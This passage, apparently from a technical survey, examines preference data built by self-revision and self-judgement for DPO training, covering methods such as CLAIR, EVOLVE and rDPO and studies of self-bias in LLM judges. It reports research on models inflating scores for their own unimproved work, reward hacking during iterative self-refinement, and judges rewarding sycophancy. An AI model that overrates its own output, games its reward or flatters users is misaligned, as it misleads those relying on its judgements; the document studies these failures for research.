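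The full revision corrects the error, but it also adds a greeting and a technical term, and it is much longer. The DPO loss contains no information about which of these changes made the response better, so the policy learns some of each.

The small edit removes most of this ambiguity. The margin is a sum over tokens, and the opening words "The Moon" have the same probability in both responses, so their terms cancel exactly. The shared ending doesn't cancel exactly, because it follows different words, but its contribution is usually small. Nearly all of the training signal therefore favours "rotates once per orbit" over "does not rotate".

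*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) builds pairs this way under the name CLAIR. A reviser improves the losing response with minimal changes, and the revision becomes the chosen response. Even so, the two responses had only 43% of their distinct tokens in common, and turning one into the other took 1,108 insertions, deletions and substitutions on average. This was still the closest match among the datasets compared. The reviser is generally a stronger model than the policy, so CLAIR doesn't show whether the policy could find the fault itself.

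Making a response worse avoids that difficulty, since it is easier to introduce a fault than to find one. *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for instructions with several constraints. The model answers the full instruction to produce the chosen response, then answers a version with some constraints removed to produce the rejected one. In one example, the full instruction asks for a four-line poem about night, with five words per line and no mention of the moon or stars, and the rejected response has three lines and mentions stars. The two responses tend to be similar in style because the same model writes both in the same way.

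Training on such pairs raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.1% to 23.9%, and that of Qwen2 7B from 15.5% to 20.1%, without making answers noticeably longer. Some of the gain may come from another part of the method, which gives tokens different weights.

Worsened responses have two weaknesses. The model may happen to satisfy a constraint even after the developer removes it, for example by writing four lines anyway, in which case the rejected response is no worse than the chosen one. The added fault may also be one the policy would never commit. If a policy usually generates the claim that the Moon does not rotate, training it to avoid the claim that the Moon rotates twice per orbit does little to correct the error.

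### When the revision is no better than the draft

Training on a draft and its revision can make a model much worse. Huang and colleagues tested Self-Correct, a method in which the model corrects its own answers to produce preference data. It cut Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 21.1% to 8.0%, or to 6.2% with a different set of instructions. In the first of these runs, the share of constraints the model met on CFBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, fell from 64% to 52%. Qwen2 7B lost only 1.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the same instructions, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

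Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, found little harm or benefit from rewriting responses. They applied *Self-Refine* to the responses in a preference dataset and trained Llama 3 8B on the result with DPO. The uncorrected win rate was 5.9% with the original data and 7.3% with the revised responses, but the length-corrected rate barely changed, going from 11.9% to 11.8%. When they instead had GPT-4o rewrite unclear prompts and then generated new responses, the length-corrected rate reached 18.8%. They argue that an unclear prompt limits how good any answer can be, and that revising the answer doesn't remove that limit.

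A more basic problem is that many models may not be able to improve their own answers. In *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a range of models to revise their answers to 256 prompts. They tried three wordings of the revision request, one of which required the model to analyse strengths and weaknesses first, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. They found no clear evidence that the models could improve their answers, and some answers got worse.

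### Teaching a model to revise

Zeng and colleagues therefore train the skill of revising together with the preference for better answers, in a method called EVOLVE. First, the model learns to write the chosen response both from the prompt alone and from the prompt plus the rejected response and a request to improve it. Preference training then adds a second loss to DPO. Let $m_r$ be the margin of the pair when the model sees the rejected response as a draft, and $m_c$ the margin when it sees the chosen response as a draft. The added loss simplifies to

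$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SR}} = \left(m_r - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(m_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first term trains the model to prefer giving the better response over repeating a bad draft, and the second trains it to prefer repeating a good draft over replacing it with a worse response. Both use a target margin of one half, as IPO does. The second term matters because a model that always changes its draft will make some good drafts worse.

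After training on 30,000 existing pairs, the model answers 5,000 new prompts and revises each answer three times. A reward model scores the four versions to produce new preference pairs, and the next round repeats this with 10,000 more prompts. Zeng and colleagues also tried the method without the reward model, always treating the fourth answer as chosen and the first as rejected. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after two rounds, both for direct answers and for answers the model has revised three times.

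| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama, revised | Mistral 7B, direct | Mistral, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 15.9 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 9.2 |
| Self-Rewarding | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.9 | 8.5 |
| Repeated DPO with reward model | 34.1 | 34.5 | 39.5 | 7.3 |
| EVOLVE, fourth answer over first | 28.4 | 41.3 | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| EVOLVE with reward model | 45.0 | 62.3 | 39.3 | 46.4 |

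EVOLVE taught both models to revise. Without that training, Mistral lost most of its win rate when it revised its answers. After repeated DPO, for example, the rate fell from 39.5% to 7.3%. EVOLVE's effect on direct answers is less consistent, and that effect is what matters if revision is only used to make training data. With a reward model, EVOLVE beat repeated DPO by 11 points for Llama but did not beat it for Mistral.

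The version without a reward model is the better test of self-refinement. Over two rounds, it raised Llama's direct win rate by 9.3 points, about a third of the gain with the reward model. Mistral's rose by 6.0 points and ended level with Self-Rewarding, which started from a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs from this version are very noisy. It also still depends on outside judgement, because the model first learned to revise from existing labelled datasets.

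Their ablations, in which they remove or replace one component at a time, help explain the gains. Without the revision examples in the first stage, quality went up and down from one revision to the next. Without the DPO loss, both direct and revised answers improved more slowly, probably because the drafts were worse. Using a different reward model made little difference to the length-corrected rates. In the test most relevant to preference data, they replaced the chain of revisions with four independent answers to each prompt, and models trained on those answers did consistently worse. Revision therefore did more than give the reward model several answers to choose from.

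### How much the criticism contributes

EVOLVE's standard method revises answers without a written criticism. When Zeng and colleagues had the trained model evaluate each answer before revising it, the answers still improved, but less than when the model revised them directly. They attribute the smaller improvement to the model's limited ability to evaluate itself. However, the comparison favours direct revision, because the model had been trained to do that.

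Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, removed more of the procedure. They gave models the fixed instruction "please generate a better response", sometimes after a draft and sometimes directly after the question, with no draft to improve. The table shows how often the new answers beat the original ones.

| Model | Instruction only | Draft and instruction |
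|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 70.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.2% | 95.2% |

The instruction alone produced just over 40% of the improvement in average score that the draft and instruction produced together. A revision that beats its draft is therefore weak evidence that the model found anything wrong with the draft, because the model may only have responded to a request for more effort. The draft also contributes, but these experiments don't show whether the model corrects the draft's faults or just adds to it.

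The gains seem hard to reconcile with the failures that Zeng and colleagues found. The two groups used different prompts, datasets and reward models, any of which could explain the difference. Length may be another factor, since Ma and colleagues warn that longer answers tend to get higher ratings. In their opening example, the prompt is a riddle about what runs around a yard without moving, and the draft is "A fence." The improved answer gives the same solution and adds an explanation of what a fence does.

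Ma and colleagues also used the instruction in training. The policy learns to produce the chosen response after seeing the rejected one and the instruction, and to avoid producing the rejected response after seeing the chosen one. InSPO also shows the policy the other response, but without an instruction. To test whether the wording mattered, Ma and colleagues replaced "better" with "another" or "worse". With Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO gave an average reward of 1.21. Further training raised it to 1.52 with "better", 1.46 with "another" and 1.33 with "worse".

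The neutral wording therefore kept about four fifths of the gain, and even the opposite wording kept more than a third. Most of the benefit must come from the other response in the prompt or from the additional training, which the DPO model did not receive. The wording matters more when the model answers questions after training. Adding "worse" at that point lowered the reward of a model trained with ordinary DPO from 1.21 to 1.09.

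These results concern general preferences, where a model may already know what a better answer looks like. Criticism helps more when it contains a fact or principle that the revision would otherwise miss. In *Constitutional AI*, the principles specify what kind of fault the model should look for. But a developer who writes a very specific prompt may be supplying the answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) avoids feedback prompts with task-specific information when it tests *Self-Refine*, because they can artificially inflate the results. For example, a prompt that asks whether the answer gets the Moon's rotation right would inflate them by pointing the model to the error.

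To measure what the criticism adds, a developer could revise each draft separately using a criticism of that draft, a criticism of another draft, and only a request to improve it. If all three work equally well, generating the criticism wastes compute.

### Scoring the rewritten pairs

*Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (Gallego, 2024) describes rDPO, which adds a reward model to check the revisions. A teacher model, Mixtral, drafts a response, criticises it and revises it. For safety, for example, Mixtral is prompted to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its draft, then to rewrite the draft without it. A smaller student model then trains on the pairs, so the method combines self-refinement by the teacher with distillation into the student.

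The reward model gives the revision a score $s_r$ and the draft a score $s_o$. Gallego converts these scores into a probability $\tau$ that the revision is better, and uses the soft-label loss from the previous section with $\alpha = 1 - \tau$. The loss therefore stops increasing the policy's preference for the revision once that preference reaches $\tau$. Gallego offers two formulas for $\tau$. The first is $s_r/(s_r+s_o)$, so scores of 4 and 3 give $\tau = 0.57$, and the preference stops increasing at a margin of only 0.29. The second sets $\tau$ to 1 if the revision scores higher and to 0 otherwise.

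The second formula mishandles equal scores by setting $\tau$ to 0, which reverses the label and makes the draft the chosen response. In Gallego's safety experiment the scores are only 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe, so a revision that doesn't change the verdict produces a tie. About 18% of the revisions were unsafe. If the draft was unsafe too, under the second formula the student learns to prefer one unsafe answer to another, while the first formula requires dividing zero by zero. It would be better to drop such pairs.

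rDPO raised the average safety score of Zephyr 7B from 0.03 to 0.96, while DPO on the same data raised it to 0.86. For another 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.98 with rDPO and 0.94 with DPO. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied both the training scores and the final ones, so the students may have learned to score well on that classifier.

In a second experiment, which trained the student to resist prompts asking it to play a role, Mixtral scored its own revisions. GPT-4, which evaluated the results separately, gave the top score to 83% of answers after rDPO and 77% after DPO. In a third experiment, on flattery, both methods made feedback on users' arguments more objective, but GPT-4's rating of the feedback's quality fell from 4.6 to 4.1, a drawback of the rewritten data that the reward model did not remove.

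### How rewriting goes wrong

A revision may be longer or smoother without being better. The riddle is a harmless case, and the results of Lee and colleagues, where only the uncorrected win rate rose, suggest the same problem across a dataset. One test is to have the model produce a second rewrite of each original draft, about as long as the revision, with instructions to improve the wording but keep every claim unchanged. If an outside judge prefers these polished drafts to the originals 65% of the time, and prefers the real revisions to the originals 70% of the time, most of the improvement is polish. The policy is a poor judge for this test because its scores can keep rising under repeated revision while quality does not.

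Revision can also introduce factual errors. A revision of response A might add that the far side of the Moon is always dark, which is false but sounds like a helpful detail. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used revisions by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and people to train separate models to correct the answers of eleven others. They checked for added errors on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods. Correction improved reliability by 4% to 6% on average, and they conclude that it added no false content. But all three sizes of correcting model made GPT-4's answers less reliable, by 0.2% to 1.2%. GPT-4 had fewer errors to fix than weaker models did, so new errors were more likely to outweigh the corrections.

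An overall score doesn't show how many errors the revisions fixed and how many they added. Suppose 60 of 100 drafts are correct and 64 of their revisions are. The model may have corrected four wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 14 and spoiled ten. In the second case, if the developer always chooses the revision, 10 of the 24 pairs in which correctness changed train the policy to prefer a wrong answer over a right one. To measure this, the developer can have the model revise drafts on questions with known answers and count the changes in each direction. For open-ended answers, the developer can list the claims that appear only in the revision and check a sample against outside sources. Ji and colleagues reduce unnecessary changes to good answers by first training the reviser on examples in which the right correction is an exact copy of the draft.

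The last problem affects the dataset even if every revision is better than its draft. When one procedure writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any consistent difference in style between them predicts the label. If most revisions open with "Good question!", the policy can widen the margin by making that phrase more likely, without learning what made the revisions better.

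To measure this, the developer can train a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using only length, punctuation and opening words, then test it on new prompts. Accuracy near 50% means these features offer no shortcut, while 90% means the policy could fit most labels without learning the content. After training, the developer can write correct answers in the style of the drafts and wrong ones in the style of the revisions, then compare their implicit rewards. If the wrong answers have higher rewards, the policy has learned the style.

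Small edits and worsened responses reduce the problem because both responses come from nearly the same text or the same procedure. With full revisions, the acceptance test can also help. If a revision does worse than its draft on the test, the developer can keep the pair with the draft as the chosen response, so that the style of a revision no longer always marks the better answer. EVOLVE's reward model allows this because it can score an early version above a later one, but the rule that always prefers the fourth answer to the first does not.

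## How self-judgement reinforces the model's biases

A policy that judges its own responses often scores them too high. Its self-bias is how far those scores exceed the responses' true quality. This bias can come from random scoring error, errors the model makes both when writing and when judging, or self-preference.

Random error can lead a model to give the same response four points on one attempt and three on the next, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring response will tend to keep one whose score happened to be too high. A shared error affects both what the model writes and how it judges. For example, a model that has learned that the Moon does not rotate will write that it doesn't and then score that response highly. It would score the response just as highly if another model had written it. Self-preference, by contrast, is a model's tendency to score its own output above equally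 good output from another model.

Only self-preference depends on who wrote the response. It may do no harm when the policy writes both responses in a pair, because raising both scores equally doesn't change the comparison. It distorts the label if only one response is the policy's own, as when the policy rewrites another model's answer, or if it raises scores more for responses that are more typical of the policy.

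### The highest score is usually a lucky one

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This judge is unbiased, since its errors average zero whoever wrote the response. The developer samples 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

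The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.07. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, because the two variances add up, so the highest score averages 2.93. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, and each therefore accounts for half of this score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = \frac{2.07}{\sqrt 2} = 1.46.$$

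The selected response is much better than a typical one, although a perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of 2.07. Even without any self-preference, its score is 1.46 too high, and the lowest-scoring response's score is 1.46 too low. If a developer pairs the two, the gap between their scores will be twice the real gap in quality, which matters for any method that uses the gap as a weight or an offset.

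Random error is the easiest of the three causes to deal with. Scoring the selected response again gives a fair estimate of its quality, because the new error had no influence on the selection. Averaging three scores before selecting, as Yuan and colleagues did, would cut the overestimate from 1.46 to 0.60 and raise the quality to 1.79. Both remedies work only if the errors vary each time the model scores the same response.

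### When the judge likes a worthless style

Now suppose the judge also rewards a style that doesn't affect quality, such as a confident tone. This style also has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and each unit of it adds 2 to the score. The variance of the scores rises from 2 to 6, and the quality of the selected response falls to $2.07/\sqrt 6$, or 0.84. Its style is 1.69 standard deviations above average, so selection now favors style twice as strongly as quality.

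The style could also lower quality, for example if a response written in a confident tone omits necessary qualifications. The last row of the table covers this case, with an assumed correlation of −0.6 between style and quality.

| What affects the score besides quality | Quality, best of 4 | Overestimate, best of 4 | Quality, best of 32 | Overestimate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
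| Random error and a worthless style | 0.42 | 2.10 | 0.84 | 4.22 |
| Random error and a harmful style | −0.11 | 2.06 | −0.22 | 4.15 |

In the last row, the selected response is worse on average than one picked at random, and sampling more responses makes it even worse. Averaging several scores hardly helps because every score is biased toward the style. With the worthless style, averaging three scores raises the quality of the response selected from 32 only from 0.84 to 0.90.

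When a model judges its own responses, its bias toward a certain style carries over into the preference pairs. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, the two differ more in style than in quality, and DPO trains the policy to write in the style of the higher-scoring response. If the new model scores that style as highly as the old one did, the effect can build up over further rounds.

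### Scores that rise while quality stays the same

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured self-bias in six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2-7B. The tasks were translating into English from Yoruba and three other languages, writing a text that had to include about 30 given words, and solving mathematics problems. Each model revised its answers up to ten times with the *Self-Refine* procedure. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score.

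Xu and colleagues used two measures of self-bias. The first is the average difference between the model's score $\hat s_i$ for response $i$ and its true quality $q_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat s_i - q_i).$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. If a model overrates one response by 6 points and underrates three others by 2 points each, its bias is zero. The second measure, distance skewness, detects this. With $x_i$ as the error $\hat s_i - q_i$, it is

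$$\text{dSkew} = \frac{S - D}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{(i,k)} |x_i + x_k|, \qquad D = \sum_{(i,k)} |x_i - x_k|,$$

where both sums run over all pairs, including each response paired with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if all of them are the same non-zero number. In the example, it is 0.33.

One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before revision and again after ten revisions. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error subtracted 5, to a minimum of −25.

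| Model | Annotator's score, before → after | Model's own score, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

By the end, all three models found almost no errors in translations that had not measurably improved. GPT-4's distance skewness rose from 0.452 to 0.692. Gemini's first bias value does not match its average scores, which imply a value of 8.4, but this does not change the pattern.

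One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4's first translation described rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the annotator gave it −11. After two revisions, the translation still said that "non-diabetic" rats had developed diabetes, and the main changes were to words such as "Presently" and "elaborated". The annotator still gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

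The acceptance rule alone would make the scores rise, so these results do not show that GPT-4 preferred its own work to anyone else's. If all ten revisions were as bad as the draft and only the scoring errors varied, the model would still keep whichever version happened to score highest. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they had models sample several translations and pick the best. With LLaMA2-7B, self-bias was 8.75 for a single sample, 14.1 for the best of 4, 19.8 for the best of 8 and 20.9 for the best of 32. They describe no human scoring for this test, so they presumably measured the bias against BLEURT, an automatic score for similarity to a reference translation that they used for most of their translation results. The bias probably levels off because no score can exceed 0.

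The mathematics results are better evidence of shared errors. In one version of the test, the model sampled ten more solutions instead of grading its own, then adopted the most common answer. Self-bias still rose as the model repeated this process. Wording doesn't affect a vote on final answers, so the likely cause is shared errors rather than a preference for the model's own style.

The later translations did score higher on UniEval, another automatic measure, for fluency and ease of understanding. To test whether the models favoured their own wording, Xu and colleagues had them paraphrase 100 translations by a different system, without trying to improve them. The models' self-bias was higher for the paraphrases than for the originals. BLEURT scores fell, but BLEURT rewards similarity to a reference, so it may penalise a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. The test suggests that the models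 favour their own style, but it probably overstates the loss of quality.

Larger model size and outside feedback both reduced self-bias. The version of LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters stopped becoming more biased after the fifth revision, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion continued. Outside feedback had a larger effect. It came from InstructScore, a separate model that had access to a correct translation and marked the position, type and severity of each error without giving the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 fixed the sentence about the mice in two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. GPT-4 was therefore able to correct the errors but had failed to notice them on its own. This is a best case, and a developer could not expect as much from an ordinary outside judge without a correct translation.

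*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied essay editing, a task closer to everyday preference data. The same language model edited the essays and rated them. As the editing continued, the model's ratings rose while human ratings stagnated or fell. This divergence depended on the model's size and on whether the editor and the judge shared the same context.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, object that Xu and colleagues assume models and people use the scoring scale in the same way. A judge that is lenient with all outputs will appear biased towards its own. The objection applies to the starting values, such as GPT-3.5's 19.6, but less to the increases, since constant leniency would affect scores equally before and after revision.

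Their own method separates leniency from self-preference by comparing several judges and writers. In simplified form, judge $j$'s score for a response by model $m$ is

$$\hat s = \delta_j + \beta_j q + \gamma_j \mathbb{1}[m = j],$$

where $q$ is the average human score. The judge's leniency is $\delta_j$, its sensitivity to quality is $\beta_j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the bonus it gives its own responses. With 5,364 responses from nine models, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a positive bonus for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for two older Claude models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B. Self-preference is therefore not a general property of language models, at least by this measure.

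### How much of it is self-preference?

Early measurements made self-preference look very strong. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The paper uses the difference between these rates as its measure of self-preference. GPT-4's score of 0.52 was the highest among eight models.

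A perfectly fair judge could get an even higher value. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs and people vote for the wrong response 10% of the time. People then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two thirds of those votes are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better response agrees with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, which gives a self-preference of 0.67. In the actual data, people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs without a tie, which is close to the 86% in this example.

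Wataoka and colleagues' explanation of self-preference is more useful for self-refinement than their measure of it. They suggest that models favour text with low perplexity, which is text that is predictable to the model. Perplexity is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Most of the open models they tested favoured the more predictable response, four of them more strongly than people did. In most of these models, the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. A model's own text tends to be predictable to it, so favouring predictable text would look like self-preference.

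If this is right, the bias remains even when the policy writes both responses. The response closer to the policy's usual wording has an advantage, and training on the resulting labels makes the policy's output less varied. For the Moon question, the policy could prefer a familiar misconception to an unfamiliar explanation. But Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities, and later work on newer models found a weaker connection between the bias and perplexity.

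Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to take quality into account with the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate three other strong models give them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, but the three models gave it 54.5%, so it slightly underrated itself. The three models agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test items, so they are a usable but rough standard.

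Larger models had DBG scores closer to zero. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Rewriting both responses in the same style also reduced the scores, from 18.7 to 7.2 for one version of Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with part of the bias coming from favouring familiar wording.

However, small models may score high because of poor judgement rather than self-preference. If a weak model should win 8% of comparisons with a much stronger one but picks winners at random, it will choose its own response 50% of the time and have a DBG score of 42. Measuring self-preference therefore requires controlling for poor judgement as well as for quality.

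Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added such a control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions where the judge's own response was worse than a reference response and measured the probability that the judge still picked its own. They then replaced the judge's response with another model's response that was also worse than the reference, and measured the probability that the judge picked that one. If the two probabilities are equal, the errors come from poor judgement, and only the amount by which the first exceeds the second counts as self-preference.

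Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty about hard items, and only the remaining 10.4% exceeded the control. (The abstract uses the 89.6% figure for a different quantity, but this reading matches the main text and conclusion.) Results varied widely between judges, as this selection shows.

| Judge and test | Chance of picking its own worse response | Excess over another model's worse response |
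|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, academic questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, academic questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 42.7% | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

About a third of the effect remained for the top two judges, while GPT-4 was more likely to pick another model's inferior summary than its own. An average of such different results is a poor guide to any particular judge. The control is also limited because two responses that are both worse than the reference may not be equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and got similar but less precise results.

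They also found that larger models tended to show more self-preference, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. The contradiction disappears if small models' high DBG scores came mostly from guessing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They excluded judges that could not recognise clear differences in quality and tested the rest on pairs that two strong models had scored almost equally. More capable judges were not fairer, and some were less fair. Having the judge compare one aspect at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

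### Detailed rubrics and authorship labels

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether a judge favours its own responses even with a detailed rubric of yes-or-no criteria. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a certain test, and counted how often the judge marked failed criteria as met. They then divided this error rate for the judge's own responses by its rate for unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

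On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and the largest Qwen 3 model's was 0.8. On simple instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly so. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its errors were rare and its high ratio is less alarming. Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot. They grouped the problems by how often all twelve judges were right, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where it had made errors on its own code.

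This check rules out general difficulty but not shared errors. If GPT-5 misreads a problem while writing the code, it will probably misread it the same way while judging, and so find its own failures harder to spot than the other eleven judges do. Giving GPT-5 another model's code with the same mistake would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the judge misses the errors the policy needs to unlearn, which matters more to a developer than the cause.

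The bias also affected the grading of medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other models did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points higher. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially affected. The bias was much stronger in direct comparisons than in rubric grading. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

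In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times. Each model then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. After Chae and colleagues accounted for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same rating, the average difference was 0.003 points.

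The judges then saw a label on each selection giving its source. The average rating was about 4.9 with the label "your own selection" and 4.5 with a label naming another language model. It made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

The unlabelled test found no self-preference, but this is weak evidence about written responses because the experiment removed the familiar wording that Wataoka and colleagues say causes it. The effect of the labels suggests that introducing a draft as the model's own previous answer may raise the draft's score, so a developer should present all responses anonymously. This matters most when one response in a pair comes from the policy and the other comes from elsewhere.

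### Why uncertainty still damages the data

Roytburg and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 72B had answered an academic question wrongly, it still gave its own answer a 62% chance of being the better one. About 43 of those 62 points were not self-preference, since it gave another model's wrong answer that much too. This is good news for anyone worried that models recognise and favour their own work, but a wrong label has the same effect on DPO whatever caused it.

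The judge's errors are concentrated on hard prompts. If it picks the right response in 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, DPO would settle at a margin of 2.9 on the easy pairs and 0.2 on the hard ones. The policy would then learn almost nothing on the prompts it finds hard.

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a judge that cannot tell which response is right may fall back on shallow cues. For example, if the judge picks the more confident response in 80% of the hard pairs and the correct one in only 55%, the labels follow confidence much more closely than correctness. A policy that could distinguish responses only by confidence would settle at a margin of 1.4, compared with 0.2 for one that could distinguish them only by correctness. Training would therefore make the policy more confident on the questions it is least able to answer. A judge's uncertainty can thus produce a systematic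 bias in the trained model even if the judge has no self-preference.

Dropping pairs with near-even verdicts would avoid some of this, but not where the judge is confidently wrong.

### Written principles do not remove a bias

Developers might hope to prevent such biases by giving the judge explicit principles, as in *Constitutional AI*. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, examined what a model rewards when it judges by a detailed set of principles. They turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored responses on these 89 criteria and also ranked the same responses with the constitution as a guide.

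Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a reward model that predicts the rankings from a weighted sum of the scores. The weights show how much each kind of behaviour counted in practice. They found that the fitted model rewarded sycophancy (adapting an answer to the user's stated opinion), even though the judges were guided by the constitution when they ranked the responses.

One reason may be that sycophancy is hard to detect in a single response. Suppose a user writes, "I've always thought the Moon doesn't rotate. Is that why we see the same side?" If the model agrees, it may be flattering the user, or it may have learned the same misconception. A developer can tell which only by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. Gaebler and colleagues used this kind of comparison to score sycophancy, but a judge that ranks ordinary preference pairs isn't given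 the answer to the edited prompt, so it can't make the comparison, however clearly its principles forbid flattery.

Because the weights were visible, Gaebler and colleagues could correct the reward by penalising sycophancy. The trained models' answers then depended much less on the user's opinion, including on topics that the training data did not cover. But the correction came from people inspecting the weights, not from the principles or the model's own judgement. It also relied on the model's scores for each criterion, so it could not remove a bias in those scores.

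### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even a successful correction for one bias may strengthen another. Suppose the judge's score depends on quality, random error and two unrelated worthless styles, with a weight of 2 on the first style and 1 on the second. The highest-scoring of 32 responses is 0.78 standard deviations above average in both quality and the second style. If the developer removes the first style from the score, both figures rise to 1.19. The responses are better but more biased towards the second style, because the first style no longer affects which response is selected.

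Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed a worse outcome in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with an external reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The penalties shortened the responses as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

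The same thing could happen with self-judgement and DPO, although this experiment used neither. A length penalty can already change the verdict from response A to the shorter response B, and a judge biased towards a confident tone will not correct this.

The usual tests may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. The difference is in the responses the model writes after training, which the fixed set does not contain. Zhou and colleagues' main measure, a length-corrected win rate, does use new responses, but it does not show whether they have become more confident or more flattering.

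Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward, then sampling responses from them and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

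## Repeating the cycle over several rounds

A developer can run most of these methods more than once. The newly trained model writes responses to fresh prompts, judges them, and trains on the resulting pairs. If each new model writes and judges better than the one before, every round starts from better data. But if the judge wrongly prefers a response in the first round, DPO makes that response more probable and raises its implicit reward, so the model becomes more likely to prefer it again in the second.

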